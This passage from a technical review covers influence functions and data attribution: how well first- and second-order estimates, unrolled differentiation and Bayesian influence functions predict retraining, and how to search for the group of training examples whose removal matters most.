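With 20 removals per network, correlations between about −0.45 and 0.45 are compatible with no relationship. Most of the correlations with retraining are in that range, while those with the PBRF are far outside it. Rank correlations with the PBRF were lower in some networks, such as 0.52 in LeNet.

The PBRF is enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled data. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the images in a small MNIST training set and ranked every image by its estimated effect on its own loss. More than 80% of the mislabelled images were in the top fifth of the PBRF ranking, and influence functions also did much better than random inspection. But someone who wants to know what a newly trained network would do without certain data needs the result of retraining, which the PBRF may not resemble.

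### What a second-order term can repair

Adding a second-order term to the parameter estimate reduces only the linearisation error. The term is calculated at the same trained parameters and with the same damping as the first-order term, and it contains no information about other solutions or the effect of further training. If the linearisation error is already close to zero, as it was for single examples in most of these networks, the term can improve the estimate by almost nothing.

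In the spam filter whose training stopped early, the H_T correction changes the estimate from −0.333 to −0.367, and the third-derivative term brings it to −0.389. Together, they reduce the error relative to the PBRF from 0.072 to 0.017, but the error relative to retraining falls only from 0.899 to 0.843.

Results for single examples may not hold for groups, because the second-order term grows with the square of the group's size. Bae and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the training data for one fully connected network on a tenth of MNIST. The linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more data, so a second-order correction has more error to remove when the group is large. The warm-start gap also rose, because removing more data is more likely to change which solutions are available. This evidence comes from one small network, but it suggests that a better approximation of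 the PBRF could still predict retraining poorly.

This distinction helps explain why earlier results disagree. *Groups Don't Move as One* found that correcting the parameter change worked well for ResNet-9, but it compared the estimates with a substitute for retraining that penalises movement. Heo and colleagues retrained networks from scratch and found that Basu and colleagues' correction did not help. The experiments differ in other ways, including the groups and the measured loss, so the choice of target may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

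Researchers have also used higher-order terms to approximate networks with a single example left out. *Discriminative Jackknife* (Ahmed Alaa and Mihaela van der Schaar, 2020) uses them to put an interval of uncertainty around each prediction, and *JAWS* (Drew Prinster and colleagues, 2022) does the same for data whose distribution has shifted since training. This work is usually tested by coverage, which is how often the intervals contain the true answer. Good coverage does not show that the estimate for any particular example matches retraining. It is also weak evidence for the higher-order terms, because they are usually tiny when only one example is removed.

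### Differentiating through training

An alternative is to differentiate the training process itself, instead of assuming that it ends at a minimum. This is called unrolled differentiation. Let r be the rate at which the current parameters change as the removed examples lose weight. For gradient descent on the full dataset with step size η, each training step updates r to

r − η(Hr − g_T)

with H and g_T taken at the current parameters. Starting from r = 0, the updates add up every effect that the removed examples had along the way, including effects from early in training.

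If training converges, r stops changing when Hr = g_T, which gives the classical estimate H⁻¹g_T. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for stochastic gradient descent without assuming a convex loss. They do assume that the training run settles at a local minimum fast enough and that its step sizes shrink suitably. The result is the classical estimate plus a component in the flat directions that depends on the history of the run. In a small regression predicting concrete strength, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions contributed very little.

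The theorem gives influence functions a firmer basis in deep learning, but it concerns an infinitesimal change in an example's weight. In the model with parameters a and b, the derivative after full convergence is zero, even though removing the second example changes the cold-start solution. If training stops earlier, the derivative is nonzero, because lowering an example's weight makes the model fit it more slowly.

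Unrolling tends to predict retraining better than influence functions, but the simplest version must store or recompute Hessians throughout the run. A team led by Bae published a less demanding approximation in 2024. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC method calculates the derivative exactly. It starts from the gradient of the measured loss at the end of training and works backwards through the saved states of the run, adding up the effect of each example's weight at every step. This takes three to five times as long as training the model, and each additional test example requires another backward pass.

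Ilyas and Engstrom evaluate it with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), now a common test for neural networks:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on a test example.
3. Predict those losses by adding up the scores of the removed examples.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, then average it over test examples.

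The LDS is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in the right order, even if the predicted effects have the wrong magnitude. It uses random subsets of equal size, so it doesn't measure accuracy on coherent groups.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 data used to train a ResNet-9, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for two earlier methods, EK-FAC influence functions and TRAK, which uses randomly compressed gradients. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance. In the examples they plotted, MAGIC's predicted losses were also the right size, while the other methods' predictions were off by a factor of at least ten.

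This comparison favours MAGIC because every retraining run used the same initialisation and batch order as the original. Fixing these removes the seed noise, so the comparison measures how this particular network would have turned out. EK-FAC doesn't use the run's history, so it can at best predict a typical outcome. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the example weights causes only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training procedures need adjusting to meet this condition.

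MAGIC is linear in the example weights, so its group estimates are additive, like the classical ones. Its accuracy fell when the removed share rose to 20%, which Ilyas and Engstrom attribute to curvature in the weights. A second-order term could help because MAGIC already accounts for the starting point, the stopping point and the path between them, so most of the remaining error is the kind that such a term corrects. But the term would need second derivatives through the whole run that are accurate enough to improve on an already good first-order estimate.

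### Averaging over seeds

If the question is the average effect of retraining, both the estimate and the retraining result should be averaged over several seeds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as drawing a network from a probability distribution and ask how removing data changes that distribution. They train several networks, predict how each would change, and compare the outputs before and after the predicted changes. When a benchmark averages each retraining result over seeds, the LDS measures how well a method ranks the shifts in the mean.

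One paper describes leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset barely shifts the distribution of results across training runs, so a handful of runs can't reveal the shift, even if it was predicted accurately. The paper's experiments show that common methods can approximate the distribution after removal while failing to predict the result of an individual run.

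The mean effect may also miss an important change in how much predictions vary between runs. In a one-dimensional regression, removing one training point moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions of different runs vary much more. On MNIST, retraining without images selected using influence functions reduced the variance between runs, as predicted. A second-order correction to the average effect would not identify such examples, because it does not measure this variance.

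### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse Hessian with a cloud of networks around the trained one. The probability of each set of parameters is proportional to

exp(−L(θ) − ½γ|θ − θ₀|²)

where a larger γ keeps the cloud closer to θ₀. Reducing the weight of the removed examples by t multiplies this by exp(tL_T(θ)). The average of the measured loss f over the cloud then becomes E[f exp(tL_T)]/E[exp(tL_T)]. Its derivative at t = 0 is E[f L_T] − E[f]E[L_T], so the estimated effect of removal is

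Cov(f, L_T)

If random changes that raise the loss on the removed examples also tend to raise f, removing those examples should raise f.

Kreer and colleagues estimate the covariance without using the Hessian. They take training steps with added noise and a pull back towards θ₀, and record the losses as they go. For small changes around a minimum, the covariance is close to the damped classical estimate, ∇f·(H + γI)⁻¹g_T.

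They call the method a higher-order generalisation of that estimate because the cloud also depends on third and higher derivatives of the losses. But the method is still first-order in the example weights, and it is additive because the covariance with a sum is the sum of the covariances. A version that is second-order in the weights would add half the average of (f − E[f])(L_T − E[L_T])². For quadratic losses and a linear f, this term equals the damped H_T correction. Estimating the term reliably would probably take more samples than estimating the covariance, because it involves the square of a noisy quantity.

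In tests with ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian method's LDS was about the same as EK-FAC's and higher than that of TRAK or gradient similarity. It did slightly better than EK-FAC on smaller datasets and slightly worse, within the margin of error, on larger ones. EK-FAC was about five times as fast. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of drawing good samples.

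On the largest Pythia models tested, the Bayesian method scored 400 training sequences against 18 queries about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC. Retraining these models many times would have taken too much compute, so that test measured only speed. On the smaller models, including higher derivatives of the loss near θ₀ did not clearly improve the predictions. We would expect this if most of the error comes from the differences between retraining and the local question. Sampling error could also hide a small gain.

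### Checking an estimate in practice

The cheapest check is to compare the predicted effect with the variation between seeds. Train the network on all the data with several seeds and find the standard deviation s of the measured loss. To detect an effect of size Δ, with a standard error half as large, takes about

8(s/Δ)²

runs with the group and the same number without it. If s is 0.05, an effect of 0.05 needs 8 runs of each kind, but an effect of 0.001 needs 20,000. In the second case retraining cannot realistically confirm the estimate, and the effect is too small to matter for any single network.

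If the predicted effect is large enough to detect, the next step is to retrain without a few groups, including some with large predicted effects, some with small ones, and some random groups of the same size. Comparing the classical and second-order estimates with the retraining results, by the size and ranking of the effects, shows whether the correction is worth the extra solve.

Retraining from the existing parameters (a warm start) also requires a control run that continues for the same time on all the data. Subtracting the control's result removes much of the effect of extra training. Bae and colleagues tried this with fully connected networks, and the correlation between influence estimates and warm-start retraining rose from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.05 to 0.69 on FashionMNIST. The control does not account for other solutions a cold start might reach.

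If the estimates fail these checks, fitting only a regularised last layer and freezing the rest may make the problem convex, as Rubinstein and Hopkins did with pretrained networks. This works best when the frozen layers come from a network that was not trained on the removed examples. Otherwise those layers keep whatever they learned from the examples, and the estimate covers only the effect on the last layer.

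## Finding the group whose removal matters most

The estimates so far start from a known removed set T, such as the patients of one hospital. Sometimes the group isn't known in advance, and the task is to search all groups of k examples for the one whose removal changes a given quantity most. Huang and colleagues mention a trial of small loans to more than 16,500 households, in which dropping 15 households gives a statistically significant result of the opposite sign. Checking every group of 16 households, at one second per group, would take more than 10⁴⁶ years.

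With an additive estimate, we can search for the most influential group of k examples by sorting the examples by score and taking the top k. But searching requires a more accurate estimate than predicting the effect of removing a given group, because the search picks the groups with the highest estimates, and some of those are high only because the estimate is wrong.

### Why the two top scorers can be the wrong pair

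Suppose we fit a line through the origin, y = θx, to twelve points: eight at (1, 2), two at (1, −5) and two at (3, −1). The least-squares slope is Σxy/Σx² = 0/28 = 0. We want the two points whose removal raises the slope most.

With a loss of ½(θx − y)², a point's gradient at θ = 0 is −xy and its curvature is x². The classical score is 5/28 = 0.179 for each point at (1, −5) and 3/28 = 0.107 for each point at (3, −1). The exact effects of removing one point are 5/27 = 0.185 and 3/19 = 0.158. Both scores rank the points at (1, −5) highest, but the pair whose removal has the largest effect is the pair at (3, −1).

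| Pair removed | Classical | Rescaled | Second-order, total weight constant | Retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both at (1, −5) | 0.357 | 0.370 | 0.380 | 0.385 |
| One of each | 0.286 | 0.343 | 0.421 | 0.444 |
| Both at (3, −1) | 0.214 | 0.316 | 0.404 | 0.600 |

The two points at (3, −1) supply 18 of the 28 units of curvature. If we remove one, the other still keeps the slope low, so neither looks important alone. Statisticians call this masking. Hu and colleagues call the extra effect of removing both "amplification", and they call it "cancellation" when removing one example undoes part of the effect of removing another. Sorting examples by their individual effects can therefore miss examples that mask each other and select examples whose effects partly cancel.

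Sorting by the classical estimate can fail even when k = 1. Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 points around a line of slope −1 and added one point at (1,000,000, 1,000,000), which pulled the fitted slope to nearly +1. The outlier's leverage is so close to 1 that the line passes almost exactly through it. Its classical score is about a billionth of its true effect, so sorting by it selected an ordinary point instead.

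### The quadratic program of Basu and colleagues

Basu and colleagues search with their second-order estimate instead. Let w_i be 1 if example i is removed and 0 if it stays, and let s = H⁻¹∇f. With the total weight held constant, the estimated change in f is

c₁ Σ_i w_i a_i + c₂ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j B_ij

a_i = s·g_i, B_ij = s·H_i H⁻¹g_j

c₁ = (1 − 2p)/(1 − p)², c₂ = 1/(1 − p)²

The aim is to maximize this expression with at most k nonzero weights. The linear term contains the classical scores. The matrix B adds a term for every ordered pair, which increases the total when an example with high curvature is removed along with one that has a large gradient. In the twelve-point regression, the entry of B for the two points at (3, −1) is 0.034, and the entry for the two at (1, −5) is 0.006.

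The limit on the number of nonzero weights makes the problem combinatorial. Basu and colleagues replace it with an L1 limit, which restricts the sum of the weights' absolute values and allows fractional weights. They then use projected gradient steps. Each step moves the weights in the direction that raises the estimate, then to the nearest point that satisfies the limit. B has n² entries, or 400 million for 20,000 examples, but it is the product of two thin matrices, so the steps can be computed without forming the full matrix.

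An implementation should also keep every weight between 0 and 1, because the program as printed has no such bound and its L1 limit alone would allow a weight of k on a single example. Hu and colleagues restate the program with weights of exactly 0 or 1. Even with the bounds, a search over fractional weights can stop at a local maximum, because the pairwise term can curve upward. Selecting the k examples with the largest weights therefore may not give the best group.

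Even a perfect solver can choose the wrong group, because the estimate it maximizes has errors. For the twelve points, the program's best answer is the mixed pair, with an estimated effect of 0.421. That pair is better than the one found by sorting, but its true effect is 0.444, compared with 0.600 for the best pair.

Basu and colleagues tested the program on a logistic regression with 20,000 synthetic points, five features and four classes. For groups of 10% to 30% of the data, they compared the program's choice with the points that had the highest classical influence scores and with the average of 100 random groups. The program's groups had higher influence, especially when the groups were large. But they measured that influence with the second-order estimate itself, and did not report retraining the model without the chosen groups.

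This evidence is circular, because a method that maximises a score should beat other methods on that score whether or not the score is accurate. It is also unclear from the paper whether the classical groups received second-order scores. If they kept their first-order scores, part of the gap could come from the different formula. The paper's retraining tests support the second-order estimate for logistic regression, but those tests used random groups and groups from one class, not groups chosen to maximise the estimate.

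Heo and colleagues also tried Basu and colleagues' correction in their image-selection test, in which they trained a small neural network on the chosen images. Adding the correction to the classical scores improved the selections, but they were still worse than random ones for most selection sizes.

### Recomputing after each removal

Adaptive greedy selection removes the example with the highest score, refits the model, recalculates every score and repeats until it has removed k examples. In the twelve-point regression, it first removes a point at (1, −5), which raises the slope to 0.185. Removing the other point at (1, −5) would then raise the slope to 0.385, but removing a point at (3, −1) raises it to 0.444, so the method removes one point from each location. Recalculating the scores accounts for the examples already removed, but it cannot reverse a bad first choice.

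Hu and colleagues prove that, for a family of linear regressions with cancellation, adaptive selection finds the most influential pair if that pair contains the most influential single example. They also show that adaptive selection fails on clusters of identical examples like the ones above.

A theorem guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best possible value if the score never falls as examples join the group and is submodular, meaning that an example adds less as the group grows. Masking means that the score is not submodular. For example, the first point at (3, −1) adds 0.158 to the slope and the second adds 0.442. Hu and colleagues show that the second-order estimate is not generally submodular either.

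Hu and colleagues compared the adaptive method with a plain sort on a linear regression for concrete strength, a logistic regression on waveforms, and a small network trained on 5,000 MNIST images. They measured the effect of removing each chosen group by retraining the model without it, using 50 test points for each model. The adaptive method had the larger average effect at every group size in all three models, and it won on more test points.

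The network experiments averaged over five training runs to reduce noise. They also removed five images at a time and restarted from the previous parameters, which cut each retraining from 30 epochs to 8. Selecting up to 50 images for each of the 50 test points still took about 28 hours on a GPU, while the linear regression experiments took less than 20 seconds.

### Failures in linear regression

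Huang and colleagues ask a more practical question, whether removing less than about 1% of the data can reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. They count a method as failing if such a group exists but refitting without the method's chosen group does not reverse the sign. The method does not have to find the smallest such group, because a result that reverses when three examples are removed is nearly as worrying as one that reverses when two are.

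Three of their six tests used synthetic data: the single outlier, a small distant cluster that reverses the overall trend, and a cluster beside data with almost no spread in x. The other three used real data:

- In measurements of two genes in 65,539 mouse cells, removing 172 cells changes the slope from 0.536 to −0.003.
- In a sample of 340 house sales, removing three changes the slope of price against pool area from 208 to −7.
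- In a sample of about 130 sparrows, removing one bird changes the coefficient for head length from −0.69 to 0.40.

The table also covers two specialised solvers for linear regression. NetApprox solves a series of linear programs, and FH-Gurobi uses a commercial optimiser. A warm start first solves a version with fractional weights.

| Method | Failures in six tests | Time for 75,000 examples and 50 features |
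| --- | --- | --- |
| Sort by classical influence | 5 | 0.03 seconds |
| Sort by exact single effects | 4 | 0.05 seconds |
| Greedy, classical influence | 1 | 63 seconds |
| Greedy, exact single effects | 0 | 76 seconds |
| NetApprox | 1 | 60 minutes |
| FH-Gurobi | 5 | 4 minutes |
| FH-Gurobi, warm start | 2 | 66 minutes with only 10 features |

Both sorting methods failed on the gene data even when allowed to remove 656 cells, almost four times the 172 needed. Both greedy methods found those 172 cells. The greedy method that uses classical scores failed only on the single outlier, where there is no second step to correct the first.

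These results favour greedy selection with exact single effects, but all six datasets have few features and a few points of extreme leverage, most of which a scatter plot would reveal. Huang and colleagues also built artificial data on which greedy methods fail, but they found no realistic case in which greedy selection with exact single effects fails.

### Sorting by rescaled influence

For least squares, the rescaled influence function gives the exact effect of each single removal, so the second row of the table also shows the results of sorting by rescaled influence. Rescaling corrected the failure on the lone outlier but none of the failures caused by masking.

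Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the rescaled score on a problem that suits it. They added one mislabelled test image, such as a car labelled "truck", to the training data of their Truck vs Automobile classifier. After training the logistic regression, they predicted how removing that image would change the model's output for the same image. Across repetitions with different images, the rescaled predictions were much closer to the results of retraining than the classical ones, which were usually too small.

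This matters for detecting poisoned data, which are examples someone planted to change a model's behaviour. If a planted image has leverage 0.6, its classical score is about 40% of its effect, and harmless images may rank above it. But the test involved only one planted image at a time. Ten planted near-copies would form a masked group, and their rescaled scores could again be far too small.

### Work on group effects in 2026

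Three papers from 2026 model group effects in larger or less convex models, but each solves a somewhat different problem from finding the most influential group to remove.

Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, predict how useful a subset of text will be for pretraining a language model. They add up a relevance score for each example and combine the sum with a term based on

|Σ_T φ_i|² = Σ_T |φ_i|² + 2 Σ_{i<j} φ_i·φ_j

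where T is here the set of examples kept and φ_i is a compressed description of an example, built from the model's last layer and its prediction errors. The products φ_i·φ_j are large for similar examples, so the term can penalise redundancy. The form comes from a bound on the benefit of one training step. The bound's coefficient is impractical to calculate, so they set the weights on separate development data.

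They checked the predictions by retraining a model with 50 million parameters on many subsets of a pool of 10 billion tokens (word pieces). The rank correlation between predicted and actual results, averaged over five question-answering benchmarks, was 0.361. The best competing method, which compares gradients during training, reached 0.174. Dropping the terms based on φ lowered the correlation from 0.360 to 0.086. These terms also include each example's own length |φ_i|, so interactions between examples may not explain the whole gain.

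The benefit depended on how much data was removed. On one benchmark of science questions, Min and colleagues compared the full score with its additive part:

| Share of data kept | Additive part | Full score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | −0.29 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 99% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

When only 1% of the data was removed, the interaction terms made no difference. Once the descriptions are ready, the method can screen many candidates, scoring 100,000 subsets in about five seconds. But with a rank correlation of 0.36, the top candidate could easily be a poor choice. A model with 1 billion parameters had a slightly lower loss when trained on selected data than on random data (2.942 against 2.964), which supports the selection but does not test the predictions for individual subsets.

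*Groups Don't Move as One* splits a given group into clusters of examples with similar gradients. Each cluster contributes a direction of parameter change, and the group's curvature determines how far to move along each one. The median R² values given earlier, 0.945 for logistic regression and 0.975 for ResNet-9, are for two clusters. With one cluster, they were 0.891 and 0.965. Badó and Fenech also combine clustering with influence functions in *Clustered Influence Functions* (2026).

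The clusters help with a search because a group with almost no estimated effect may consist of two halves with large, opposite effects. The paper found that estimates tend to be less accurate for groups whose members' scores vary widely. However, it measured accuracy against the proximal Bregman response rather than retraining, and the method does not itself search for an influential group.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a group by how much removing it would increase uncertainty about the model's output on a test example. It calculates the score with a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that here treats the trained network as linear in its parameters. The score can account for masking, since removing one of two duplicates barely increases the uncertainty but removing both can increase it a lot.

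Computing that score requires the rest of the dataset, so Tailor and colleagues replace it with the reduction in uncertainty from training on the group alone. This has the opposite effect on duplicates. Once one copy is in the group, the other adds little, so a greedy search tends to leave it out. The two scores agree when the assumed noise is very large, but both then become a sum of one term per example, with no interactions between examples.

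The replacement score is not submodular in general, although they say it is, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection does not follow. Suppose a model has two independent parameters with variance 1, the test output equals the first parameter, and measurements have noise of variance 1. Measuring only the second parameter does not change the uncertainty about the output. But if the sum of the parameters has already been measured, measuring the second parameter lowers the output's variance from 0.67 to 0.60, so the benefit of that measurement has grown.

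Tailor and colleagues report competitive results when removing top-ranked groups, finding planted examples, and retraining on selected subsets, with examples from a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. The regression version of their score ignores labels, so it can identify examples the model relies on but doesn't indicate whether removing them would raise or lower the loss.

### Choosing a method and confirming the group

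For a linear or small logistic regression, greedy selection with exact or Newton-step single effects is the best default. If the model is too large to refit k times, removing several examples per step requires fewer refits, but examples within a batch may mask each other. Sorting by rescaled influence is reasonable when leverages vary but the examples overlap little. The quadratic program is worth trying for generating candidates, especially for large groups in convex models.

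Two additions to the search help against masking. The first is to score each cluster of near-duplicates as a single candidate, using a Newton step for the whole cluster. The second is to try swapping chosen points for unchosen ones after the search ends. In the twelve-point regression, replacing the wrong choice in the greedy pair with the second point at (3, −1) raises the effect from 0.444 to 0.600.

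Whatever the method, the final check is to retrain without the selected group. The true effect will often be smaller than the search's estimate, even if the estimate is unbiased for groups chosen in advance, because the search tends to select groups whose effects are overestimated. A fair comparison also requires retraining without the group chosen by a plain sort, and without each of several random groups of the same size and class mix. For a neural network, each retraining needs to be repeated with several random seeds.

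If retraining without the selected group reverses a conclusion, this proves that removing that many examples can reverse it, however crude the search was. If the conclusion holds, a more influential group may still exist. For linear regression, Huang and colleagues point to algorithms that calculate a lower bound on how many examples must be removed to reverse a coefficient's sign. If that bound is above k, removing any k examples will not reverse the sign.
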